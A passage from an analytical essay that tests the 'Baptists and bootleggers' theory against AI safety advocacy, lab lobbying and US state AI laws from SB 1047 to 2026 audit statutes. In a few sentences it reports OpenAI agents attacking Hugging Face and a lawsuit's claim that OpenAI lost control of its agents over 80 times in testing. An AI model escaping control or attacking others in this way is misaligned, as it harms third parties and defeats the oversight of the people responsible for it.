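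Anthropic's staff do not appear to give as a bloc, either. Transformer's list of their donations includes 18 gifts to Mallory McMorrow and 11 to Abdul El-Sayed, who were rivals for the Democratic Senate nomination in Michigan. A company directing its employees' donations would have little reason to fund both.

The advocates have also taken positions that Anthropic might not have chosen. A draft federal bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have written the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law, in return for preempting many other state laws. Leicht, who liked the draft, writes that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan for agreeing to preemption. Anthropic's leaked draft bill also included preemption. After the elections, Public First Action set out its aims for 2027 in a memo. According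 to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026), they include federal AI laws that leave states free to make their own rules.

A bootlegger should care most about getting its way on a clause like this. Anthropic's published policy opposes preemption unless Congress passes stronger safeguards, so the disagreement is about how much protection is enough. Still, it suggests that $40 million did not buy the company control of the wording. Leicht attributes the disagreement to the advocates' commitment to a broad coalition of unions, child-safety groups and populists, most of whom would never trade away state laws for a narrow law on AI safety. Those allies may constrain Public First more than its biggest known donor does.

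Anthropic's gifts fit the cooperative pattern in form, since a company with a commercial interest in some of the policies is funding a group that argues for them on public-interest grounds. The staff donations look more like two groups pursuing the same rule separately, except that some people belong to both groups. There is little sign of the coordinated pattern at the federal level, because no official has assembled advocates and companies into a coalition for safety rules.

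### What the filings leave out

Arkansas requires campaign committees to report their donors, so *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots* could trace the liquor stores' money. Federal law requires the same of super PACs but not of non-profits like Public First Action, which can therefore pass on money without naming their donors. Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million had reached the super PACs this way. None of it could have come from Anthropic's restricted gift, so it must have come from other donors. Cohen told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

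Leading the Future names all its donors, although it also funds a non-profit that does not have to disclose its own. Transformer pointed out the irony that a network campaigning for transparency from AI companies was less open about its election money than Leading the Future, its main opponent.

Federal filings also have smaller gaps. They list individual donors only once their gifts total $200, and they sometimes record the wrong employer. Transformer found one donor listed under OpenAI who had left for Anthropic in 2024. Reports also arrive weeks or months after the money moves. At one point, the Citation Needed tracker showed that Public First's super PACs had spent $23.3 million but raised only $12.9 million.

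A donor's conditions do not have to appear in any filing. Anthropic's restriction on its first gift was initially private, and a donor who demanded a particular clause in a bill could keep that demand private too.

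## Open conflict between safety advocates and AI companies

While Anthropic's employees were funding safety campaigns, other advocates opposed OpenAI in court, protested outside the labs' offices and asked Congress to ban the technology the labs are trying to build. Any claim that the two sides are secretly allied has to account for these conflicts.

### OpenAI's restructuring and the subpoenas

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, whose board later controlled the company that sells ChatGPT. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended that control. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left and started the rival lab xAI, was already suing OpenAI. Encode, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety laws, asked the court to accept a brief supporting his request for an injunction. A federal judge refused the injunction in March 2025.

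The next month, former OpenAI employees, academics and non-profits published an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. In May OpenAI said the non-profit would keep control after all. The attorneys general continued to examine the revised plan. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* reports that they told OpenAI's board the plan was "subject to review" and urged the company to "amplify safety". In October 2025 they let the plan go ahead with conditions, some of them about safety.

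Commercial rivals, including Musk and Meta, had also wanted to stop the plan. Meta asked California's attorney general to intervene in December 2024. A ruling against OpenAI would have helped both rivals by making it harder for the company to raise money. The dispute concerned one company rather than a general rule, but it otherwise fits Yandle's model well, with the non-profits as Baptists and OpenAI's competitors as bootleggers.

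OpenAI suspected that Musk was funding non-profits that had criticised its restructuring. In 2025 the lawyers defending it against Musk's lawsuit subpoenaed several of these groups, including Encode and The Midas Project, a watchdog that monitors AI companies' promises. Encode and Midas both denied that Musk funded them. The lawyers also asked Encode for its communications about California's SB 53, and asked Midas which journalists, congressional offices and former employees it had spoken to about the restructuring.

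In October 2025, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, made public the demand that a sheriff's deputy had delivered to his home. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. OpenAI replied that it had good reason to ask who was behind groups that had sided with a competitor in court. In effect, its lawyers were looking for Yandle's cooperative pattern among their opponents, as Anthropic's critics look for it between Anthropic and Public First Action. Asking about Musk's money was reasonable, but it is harder to see why the lawyers needed Encode's messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

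Some activists protested at the labs' offices. In February 2025 police arrested members of Stop AI during a protest at OpenAI's building in San Francisco. That September Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in the same city, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say he would stop releasing frontier models if the other labs did too. A year later, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace, a much vaguer commitment than the one Trazzi had sought.

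### The campaign to ban superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. CBS News reported that the signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and that the organisers had also recruited the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck to appeal to President Trump's supporters. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed but said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", describing it as a demand for adequate safety measures.

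Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it in the Senate on 23 September and the House on 24 September, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Until the department had staff and rules, the bill would bar anyone from training or modifying a system that used at least 10^25 operations, or deploying one that was still unreleased.

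Under Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI, individuals who violate the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a "corporate death penalty" that would force a company to dissolve. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter and could have to surrender their technology for destruction. Casar said the bill would also ban "AI building AI".

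A few hours after Sanders presented the bill, the chief executives of two leading labs told the United Nations Security Council that they were willing to slow down. Sanders's office had already complained that the companies had taken no meaningful steps to back up such statements. That was somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which had paused training of its latest model for a little over two weeks, as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports, but this was far less than Sanders wanted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build AI first.

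The bill seems more favorable to established companies than this opposition suggests. Casar promised that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", so existing models would apparently stay on sale, but nobody could release better ones. This resembles a grandfather clause, which might appeal to a company that mainly wants protection from newcomers. However, investors value the labs largely for models they have yet to build. A freeze would prevent the labs from selling those models, and the bill would also expose their executives to criminal liability.

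The proposed ban on artificial superintelligence has committed moral supporters, but no business obviously expects to profit from it. Yandle's claim that "it takes both" implies that the ban will fail. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass, and by early November neither version had become law. But Republicans controlled Congress and the president opposed strict regulation, which would be enough to explain the failure without Yandle's theory.

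### Who polices whom

Yandle expects Baptists to police a rule in ways that protect the businesses it favours, but AI watchdogs have mostly accused the largest labs.

The best-known complaint under a state AI law came from The Midas Project in February 2026. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. Midas alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk. Midas said the company's plan required safeguards against misbehaving models at that risk level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the plan's wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty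 appears to have followed.

Part of the reason may be that SB 53 lets companies write their own plans. If a promise is ambiguous, a watchdog has to argue over what the company meant. Midas also could not take OpenAI to court, because only the attorney general can enforce SB 53. The environmental groups that Yandle described could sue polluters themselves, which made them much more useful as enforcers.

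California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, using older, general laws. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more.

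No court has ruled on the allegations. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who objected that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major lab had identified. If he is right, OpenAI's rivals stand to gain from the case, whether or not they were involved in it.

The watchdogs' choice of targets is not strong evidence against the model, because SB 53 covers only a handful of companies and there are no small ones to accuse. A better test is whether watchdogs also accuse Anthropic, the lab that critics call the bootlegger. The Center for AI Safety did so in November, when it signed the statement accusing the company of racing. A law that covered thousands of small developers would be a fairer test of whether advocates police them too.

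### A letter that both sides endorsed

Relations were much friendlier on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, when more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that competitive pressure stops any company or country from slowing down alone. Companies often cite this prisoner's dilemma when they ask for rules.

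The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic endorsed the letter outright, while OpenAI said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that Meta declined to comment. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduces a count made on the day of publication, which used LinkedIn for the number of employees:

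| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff, so the percentages probably say little about opinion in each company as a whole.

Two non-profits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode less than a year earlier. OpenAI and Encode could fight over one matter and agree on another, so a single label such as "allies" or "enemies" is misleading. Joshua Achiam, who had criticised the subpoenas, also signed the letter, though he hoped the new tools would not become sprawling or excessive.

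Encode's part in the letter comes closer to the cooperative pattern, but no company appears to have paid for it.

Endorsing the letter also required very little of the companies, because its signatories did not ask for any limit on what a lab could do now. Mowshowitz thinks this was the letter's strength, since people could sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

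### Amodei's essays and the advocates' replies

On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that the labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. He also wanted labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing did not mean halting.

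Parts of Amodei's proposal would suit a bootlegger. He asked governments to make other frontier companies match a commitment Anthropic had already made, and wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Limiting the pace of every company would tend to preserve the leader's position. But it would also delay the leader's new products, and any lab outside the agreement could use the time to catch up.

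Four days after the essay, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter to Senate leaders from a coalition that included Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The coalition called the labs' voluntary commitments "a step forward", but wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding standards. It also wanted compulsory independent audits and asked Congress to let states go beyond the federal rules.

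In his second essay, Amodei moved closer to the safety advocates' position. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and a government power to block dangerous models. He also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. He said Anthropic would try a 14-day version and had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

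The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, supported most of the rules but thought the delays too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates what each would achieve:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait, required by law | about 2 months before AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months before it automates nearly all white-collar work |
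| 14 days' wait, adopted by Anthropic throughout | about 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |

These medians come from a speculative model, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. He wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by negotiations with China. Two of his colleagues warned that approving models case by case could become "safety-washing or regulatory capture", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Andreessen had raised the charge of regulatory capture in 2023, but the safety advocates feared that the companies would get rules that were too weak.

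### Which advocates, and which rule

Open conflict is good evidence against the cooperative and coordinated patterns, at least between the people in conflict. OpenAI was not secretly funding Encode while its lawyers demanded Encode's messages. But Anthropic could fund one group while another group attacked the company. Open conflict is also compatible with the noncooperative pattern, which requires only that both sides support the same rule. A lab that opposes a ban on superintelligence could benefit from compulsory audits, much as Yandle's bootlegger wanted a ban on sales but not on drinking.

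For this reason, positions on particular rules are a better test than how the two sides talk about each other:

| Proposal | Advocates in favour | Position of the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Tools to slow AI later | Encode, Guidelight, Mowshowitz | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter |
| Compulsory independent evaluation | the coalition that wrote to the Senate, Lifland | Amodei in favour; Altman promised evaluators voluntarily and welcomed federal safety rules |
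| Government power to block models | Lifland | Amodei in favour |
| Freedom for states to go further | the coalition that wrote to the Senate | Amodei largely in favour |
| Immediate pause | Lifland, supporters of the Sanders bill | Amodei opposed |

Safety advocates and AI companies agree on the clauses in the middle of the table, so those are the ones to check for a bootlegger. A company fits that role only if the clauses burden its smaller rivals, which can't be determined from the agreement alone.

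The table also shows why "AI safety advocates" is too broad a category for the Baptist role. Some advocates want to stop the most advanced work. Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI, responding to an earlier policy essay by Amodei, argued that the world must restrict the development of powerful AI, not just its deployment. A reporting law that left development alone would not meet that demand. Others, such as Encode, have put much of their effort into disclosure and audits, which a lab can accept more easily. The groups overlap, since the Future of Life Institute organised the superintelligence statement and also signed the more moderate letter to the Senate.

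These differences cause friction among the advocates. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) complains that people in her circle consider it sophisticated to worry about over-regulation. She thinks stopping dangerous AI matters far more than avoiding the risk of stopping too much. A company looking for partners would prefer the people she is arguing with, even if it never paid or spoke to them.

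Advocates inside the labs are harder to classify as Baptists or bootleggers because they may own shares in the companies they want to restrain. Some have nevertheless supported rules that would hurt their employers. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the Sanders bill by name. Their support is good evidence that they are sincere, but it isn't evidence of their employers' motives.

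Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, proposed a test for the companies in reply to Amodei's second essay. He liked the essay, but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block models. He suggested that somebody write the strong bill Amodei had described, so that Anthropic would have to support or oppose it in public. He predicted that the company would oppose it, but said he would love to be wrong.

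## State laws: what the model predicts and what happened

State legislators have put the AI industry through something like Bullock's test since 2024. California passed a bill that its governor vetoed, then a milder one that he signed, and New York and Illinois followed. Several companies wrote letters about particular clauses, so we can compare their conduct with what Yandle's model predicts.

### Four predictions

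For a state bill on AI safety, the model predicts that:

- large labs will support it, because they expect to profit;
- small companies will oppose it, because they expect to bear the cost;
- amendments will favour incumbents;
- the bill will pass and the law will last, because advocates and companies both defend it.

An amendment favours incumbents in Yandle's sense only if it leaves their rivals with a larger share of the burden than before. Lobbying to lower compliance costs is not enough to show this, because companies nearly always lobby for lower costs, and cutting a fixed cost for everyone helps small companies most.

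Nobody seems to have published these predictions before the bills appeared. Andreessen came closest in 2023, but he did not name a company or a clause. The later laws also borrowed heavily from California's, so five similar results would not be five independent tests.

### SB 1047 and its sponsors

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its three co-sponsors fit the Baptist role well. The Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode (then Encode Justice) worried about catastrophic harm, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit, wanted the public to share in AI's benefits.

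One personal link with a lab was Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety and also advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety. According to Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, Hendrycks gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after critics called it a conflict of interest.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more computing power than any known model at the time. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, test whether a model could help someone cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage, be able to shut it down, and hire outside auditors. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have supervised them.

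A cartel would have had little reason to want some other parts of the bill. CalCompute, a public computing cluster, would have offered researchers an alternative to the few companies that dominate cloud computing. Todd O'Boyle of the trade group Chamber of Progress praised it in his letter opposing the bill, though he thought the rest of the bill outweighed the benefit (O'Boyle 2024). Another clause would have made cloud providers and AI developers set uniform prices, which could have stopped a provider from giving better terms to a lab it had invested in.

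### What each company wrote

Google and Meta, two of the largest companies the bill might have covered, opposed it. In June, Meta executive Rob Sherman complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Google warned the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, although a Reuters report on ThePrint attributes a very similar warning to Meta.

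OpenAI opposed the bill, although secondary lists of company positions disagree about this. Its letter of 21 August is headed "OPPOSE" (OpenAI, 2024). In it, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that Washington should regulate frontier models because the risks concern national security, and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon objected mainly to a state regulating the models.

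Kwon also listed federal bills that OpenAI supported. As he described them, they would back the government's AI safety institute, widen access to research computing and train workers, and none would have put a duty on OpenAI. Supporting such bills would not help a company that wanted rules to burden its rivals.

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told legislators that it did not support the bill as written but would if they made a long list of changes. A month later, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that the company was not certain. Anthropic (2024) did not ask him to sign it. Alexander counts this as support, though it was lukewarm.

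Musk was the only head of a major lab to back the bill plainly. On 26 August he said that it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass it, according to Fortune (2024). He said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. He also owned xAI, a young lab trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google, so he may have welcomed a law that burdened the leaders. But the bill would have covered xAI too once it trained a large enough model, and his motive is hard to tell.

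In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, Lovely (2024) reports that a Microsoft lobbyist said the company was officially neutral on the bill, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed it. Anthropic was therefore asking for amendments in its own name while its trade association asked legislators to reject the bill. This matches accounts from congressional staff, who told Wei and colleagues that associations take positions their members avoid in public.

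Small companies mostly behaved as predicted. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter from the incubator Y Combinator warning that vague wording could "kill California tech". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would create arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry. At least one smaller developer, Imbue, supported the bill.

The start-ups' reasons are harder to reconcile with the Baptists and bootleggers model. Nearly all of them had too little money to train an AI model that the bill covered, so they would have had no compliance costs of their own. Their stronger argument was that they might lose the open-weight models they build on, since Meta said developers would publish fewer if they might be responsible for every later use. But that could also have hurt Meta, one of the biggest companies in the world.

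Alexander concludes that opposition from three of the biggest AI companies proved the regulatory capture charge "exactly wrong". He is largely right about SB 1047, but opposition to one bill does not show that these companies would oppose every rule. The amendments are better evidence of which rules they wanted.

### Who asked for the August amendments

On 15 August a committee passed a heavily amended version of SB 1047. Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety's political arm and later the Encode lawyer whom OpenAI subpoenaed, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares his list with Anthropic's July letter.

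| What Anthropic asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Legislators abolished it but gave its main duties to an existing agency |
| Before any harm, penalise only missing or dishonest safety plans and imminent risks | Partly: fines required harm or imminent risk, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| Make the quality of a safety plan count when courts decide whether a developer took reasonable care | Legislators agreed |
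| Remove references to perjury | Legislators agreed |
| Remove the uniform pricing clause | Legislators agreed |
| Exempt people who spend less than $10 million, or 10% of the original cost if that is more, adapting a covered model | Legislators adopted the $10 million figure |
| Remove the duty on cloud providers to check customers | Legislators refused |
| Allow 15 days, instead of 72 hours, to report an incident | Legislators refused |

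Anthropic described the outcome as halfway between the original bill and the one it wanted. It had the most visible influence on the text of any company, but others also asked for changes. Calvin credits both start-ups and larger companies with the end of uniform pricing, and Wiener said in a statement quoted by Pluribus News that the amendments built on earlier changes for open-source developers.

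Most of these changes cut costs for every covered company, but the $10 million exemption removed smaller firms that adapt other people's models from coverage. Calvin's list shows that no agency could lower the $10 million figure later. Anthropic also wanted the state to be able to raise the size threshold so that the law would cover fewer models. A company seeking protection from small rivals would have asked for a power to lower the threshold, so that the law would cover more models.

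The removal of the uniform pricing clause fits the model better. Amazon and Google, which had invested billions in Anthropic, also sold computing power, and the clause might have required them to offer Anthropic's competitors the same prices. Anthropic's stated reason was that the clause had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, which was true, but the company also had a commercial interest in removing it. The same is true of its request to drop customer checks, which its investors' cloud businesses would have had to carry out.

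If the large companies had been opposing the bill to get better clauses, more of them should have changed sides after the 15 August amendments, but only Anthropic did. Eight days later, a coalition that included the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote that the amendments "fail to address the vast majority of the bill's core concerns". CCIA (2024) listed liability among those concerns. OpenAI sent its letter opposing the bill the same week.

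### The veto

The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom (2024) objected in his veto message that the bill regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He wrote that a large system doing the most basic tasks would have faced strict standards, while a smaller, more specialised one might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and promised to keep working on the problem.

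Newsom's objection is nearly the opposite of a concern about capture. The size threshold protected small companies, and a law without it would have looked more like the scrubber rule. Alexander exaggerates when he claims that nobody wanted a stricter law for small models, since the Future Society had asked the EU for a lower threshold. But the companies that fought SB 1047 were not asking for such a law, and Newsom did not propose one.

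Alexander's anonymous sources, all supporters of the bill, believe that wealthy technology investors persuaded Governor Newsom. They name Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan. Conway gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021, but Alexander admits that he does not understand why Conway opposed the bill. The sources are also not the best judges of why their own side lost. Their account is plausible mainly because the bill had won easily everywhere else.

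Of the four predictions, only the one about small companies held for SB 1047. The advocates lost even though they had a popular bill and the support of one lab owner.

### SB 53: a bill closer to what Anthropic wanted

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of academics and industry experts to advise on frontier AI. The group's final report in 2025 emphasised transparency. Wiener then rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to match the report, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* explains. The new version mainly required published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It left out the shutdown switch, checks on cloud customers and new liability for catastrophes.

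Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, saying it had considered the lessons of SB 1047. California State Assembly committee staff reported that TechNet and another industry association would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it, but warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest changes. Newsom signed the bill that autumn.

Much of the law resembles Anthropic's letter of July 2024. Companies choose what goes into their plans, the state mostly enforces honesty, and the law creates no new regulator. The ordinary deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days, which Anthropic had requested and legislators had refused a year earlier. This is the clearest sign in any state law that one lab got its preferences into law, whether because legislators listened to Anthropic or because the governor's experts reached similar conclusions.

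SB 53 was softer on Anthropic than the company's own proposal. Anthropic had proposed that a developer share liability when a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe, but the law instead sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

Removing independent audits and raising the revenue threshold both helped companies smaller than the leading labs. A developer with $200 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety plan under the earlier text but does not have to under the final one.

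Wiener's office said the bill would "establish a level playing field" by writing companies' voluntary commitments into law (California State Senate). A follower of Yandle would point to this phrase, because a company can gain when the law requires what it already does, and Anthropic had complained in 2024 that some companies had no safety plan and others had vague ones. But the duty to write a plan applies only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, and writing one will not drive them out of business. The rule can embarrass a large company that is careless about safety, but it does not protect established companies from small new competitors.

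The law has lasted so far, but it has hardly been tested. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex led to no known penalty, and the state relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The law burdens companies so little that they have little reason to campaign for repeal, so its survival is weak evidence that a coalition is protecting it. Federal attempts to override state laws are a more serious threat.

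### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. Technology trade groups had lobbied against the original bill, and the governor demanded the changes, so industry lobbying plausibly helped bring them about. Establishing which company asked for which clause is much harder than in California, where Anthropic published its list of requests.

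The amendments based the threshold on revenue instead of computing costs, which exempts start-ups that spend heavily on computing with investors' money but sell little. Incumbents have reason to fear such newcomers, so this change went against the model's prediction.

New York departed from California in one clause by keeping a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Anthropic had called that deadline a distraction for staff trying to deal with an emergency.

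### Audit laws and OpenAI's support

State laws in 2026 brought back the audits that California had cut. Illinois passed SB 315, which requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire independent auditors. California took a different approach in two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organisations" to assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and, from January 2029, bars anyone not on it from doing audits needed to comply with state law.

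OpenAI supported both California laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). It still wanted national rules, and the same day it urged Congress to pass mandatory ones. Two years earlier, it had argued that states should leave the regulation of frontier AI to the federal government. In 2024, Anthropic suggested outside auditors to Governor Newsom as one way to keep regulation adaptable, but it worried that badly written state rules for auditors would distract them from the main safety questions.

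CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that industry could not "simply grade its own homework". So the California laws had a moral case, a large company's support, and a market from which somebody could profit. On paper, they look like the best fit for Yandle's model so far.

The model fits less well when we look at who must comply. The two California laws regulate auditors, and neither requires any developer to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. An auditor must register, describe its methods, keep its reports for at least ten years, and avoid clients in which it has an interest. It may not assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the client within the past 12 months.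 Large accounting firms already run checks like these, which would be harder for a small group of researchers who recently left the labs. If the laws protect anyone from competition, it will probably be established auditors.

One feature does deserve suspicion, because an audit can help a company limit its legal liability when its AI causes harm. That is close to the court defence a bootlegger would want, one that small rivals cannot easily afford. A rival without an audit pays nothing but could be more exposed in court than OpenAI. How much protection an audit gives will depend on judges and on what auditors charge.

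These rules may also affect small companies through other laws. SB 1119, which Newsom signed a day later, requires operators of companion chatbots to get independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. If registration reduces the number of auditors, fees will rise, and the increase will burden small chatbot companies more than large ones, even though they are far from the frontier. This could be the strongest case of raised rivals' costs in any of these laws, but nobody can measure it before the register opens.

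Illinois does require an audit, but only for companies above its threshold. The audit fee will be largest relative to revenue for companies just above the threshold, but even a $1 million fee would be only 0.2% of their revenue. The start-ups that critics usually worry about are exempt.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California laws because it feared the state would set its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. Many software companies use AI models that others trained, so they may expect more audits than they want. The association's opposition to a measure that OpenAI supported suggests a dispute between makers and users of models, which dividing companies only into big and small would miss.

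OpenAI had other reasons to change its mind. It announced its support seven weeks after disclosing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it may well have wanted outsiders to vouch for it. It may also have expected harsher rules. Nine days after signing the audit laws, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of their deadlines forward by about a year and to consider stricter measures, including placing verifiers inside frontier companies and requiring a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

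### The scorecard

| Bill | Large labs support it | Small companies oppose it | Amendments favour incumbents | It passes and lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Mostly no: Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, Anthropic was lukewarm, Musk was in favour | Yes, though it exempted nearly all of them | Mostly no: the end of uniform pricing is the best exception | No: Newsom vetoed it |
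| California SB 53 (2025) | Partly: Anthropic endorsed it, trade groups objected | Unclear | No: a higher threshold and no audits | Yes, for about a year |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Unclear | Unclear | No: the revenue threshold spares newcomers with few sales | It passed, but is too new to judge |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Unclear | Unclear, and the law exempts them | Unclear | It passed, but is too new to judge |
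| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Partly: OpenAI supported them | Unclear: the recorded opposition came from a software trade group | Unclear: the link between audits and liability could favour large labs | They passed, but the register is due in 2029 |

The most regular pattern in the table is that large labs became more supportive as the bills became milder. The amendments column fits the model worst, because legislators repeatedly changed thresholds in ways that spared smaller companies.

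SB 1047 also fits poorly with R Street's account, in which advocates and established companies are on the same side. Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists R Street itself and the California Chamber of Commerce among the opponents.

### "They only care about the details"

A defender of the model can reasonably reply that Yandle's bootleggers wanted a ban on selling alcohol, not the strictest possible rule. On this view, profit-seeking companies judge a bill by whether its clauses suit their business, which would explain why OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 and Anthropic supported SB 53, a weaker bill.

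A company that simply wanted as little regulation as possible would do the same. Both it and the bootlegger want to remove clauses that cost them money, but only the bootlegger wants to keep clauses that cost its rivals money. The other company doesn't care much about those, or agrees to drop them to win allies.

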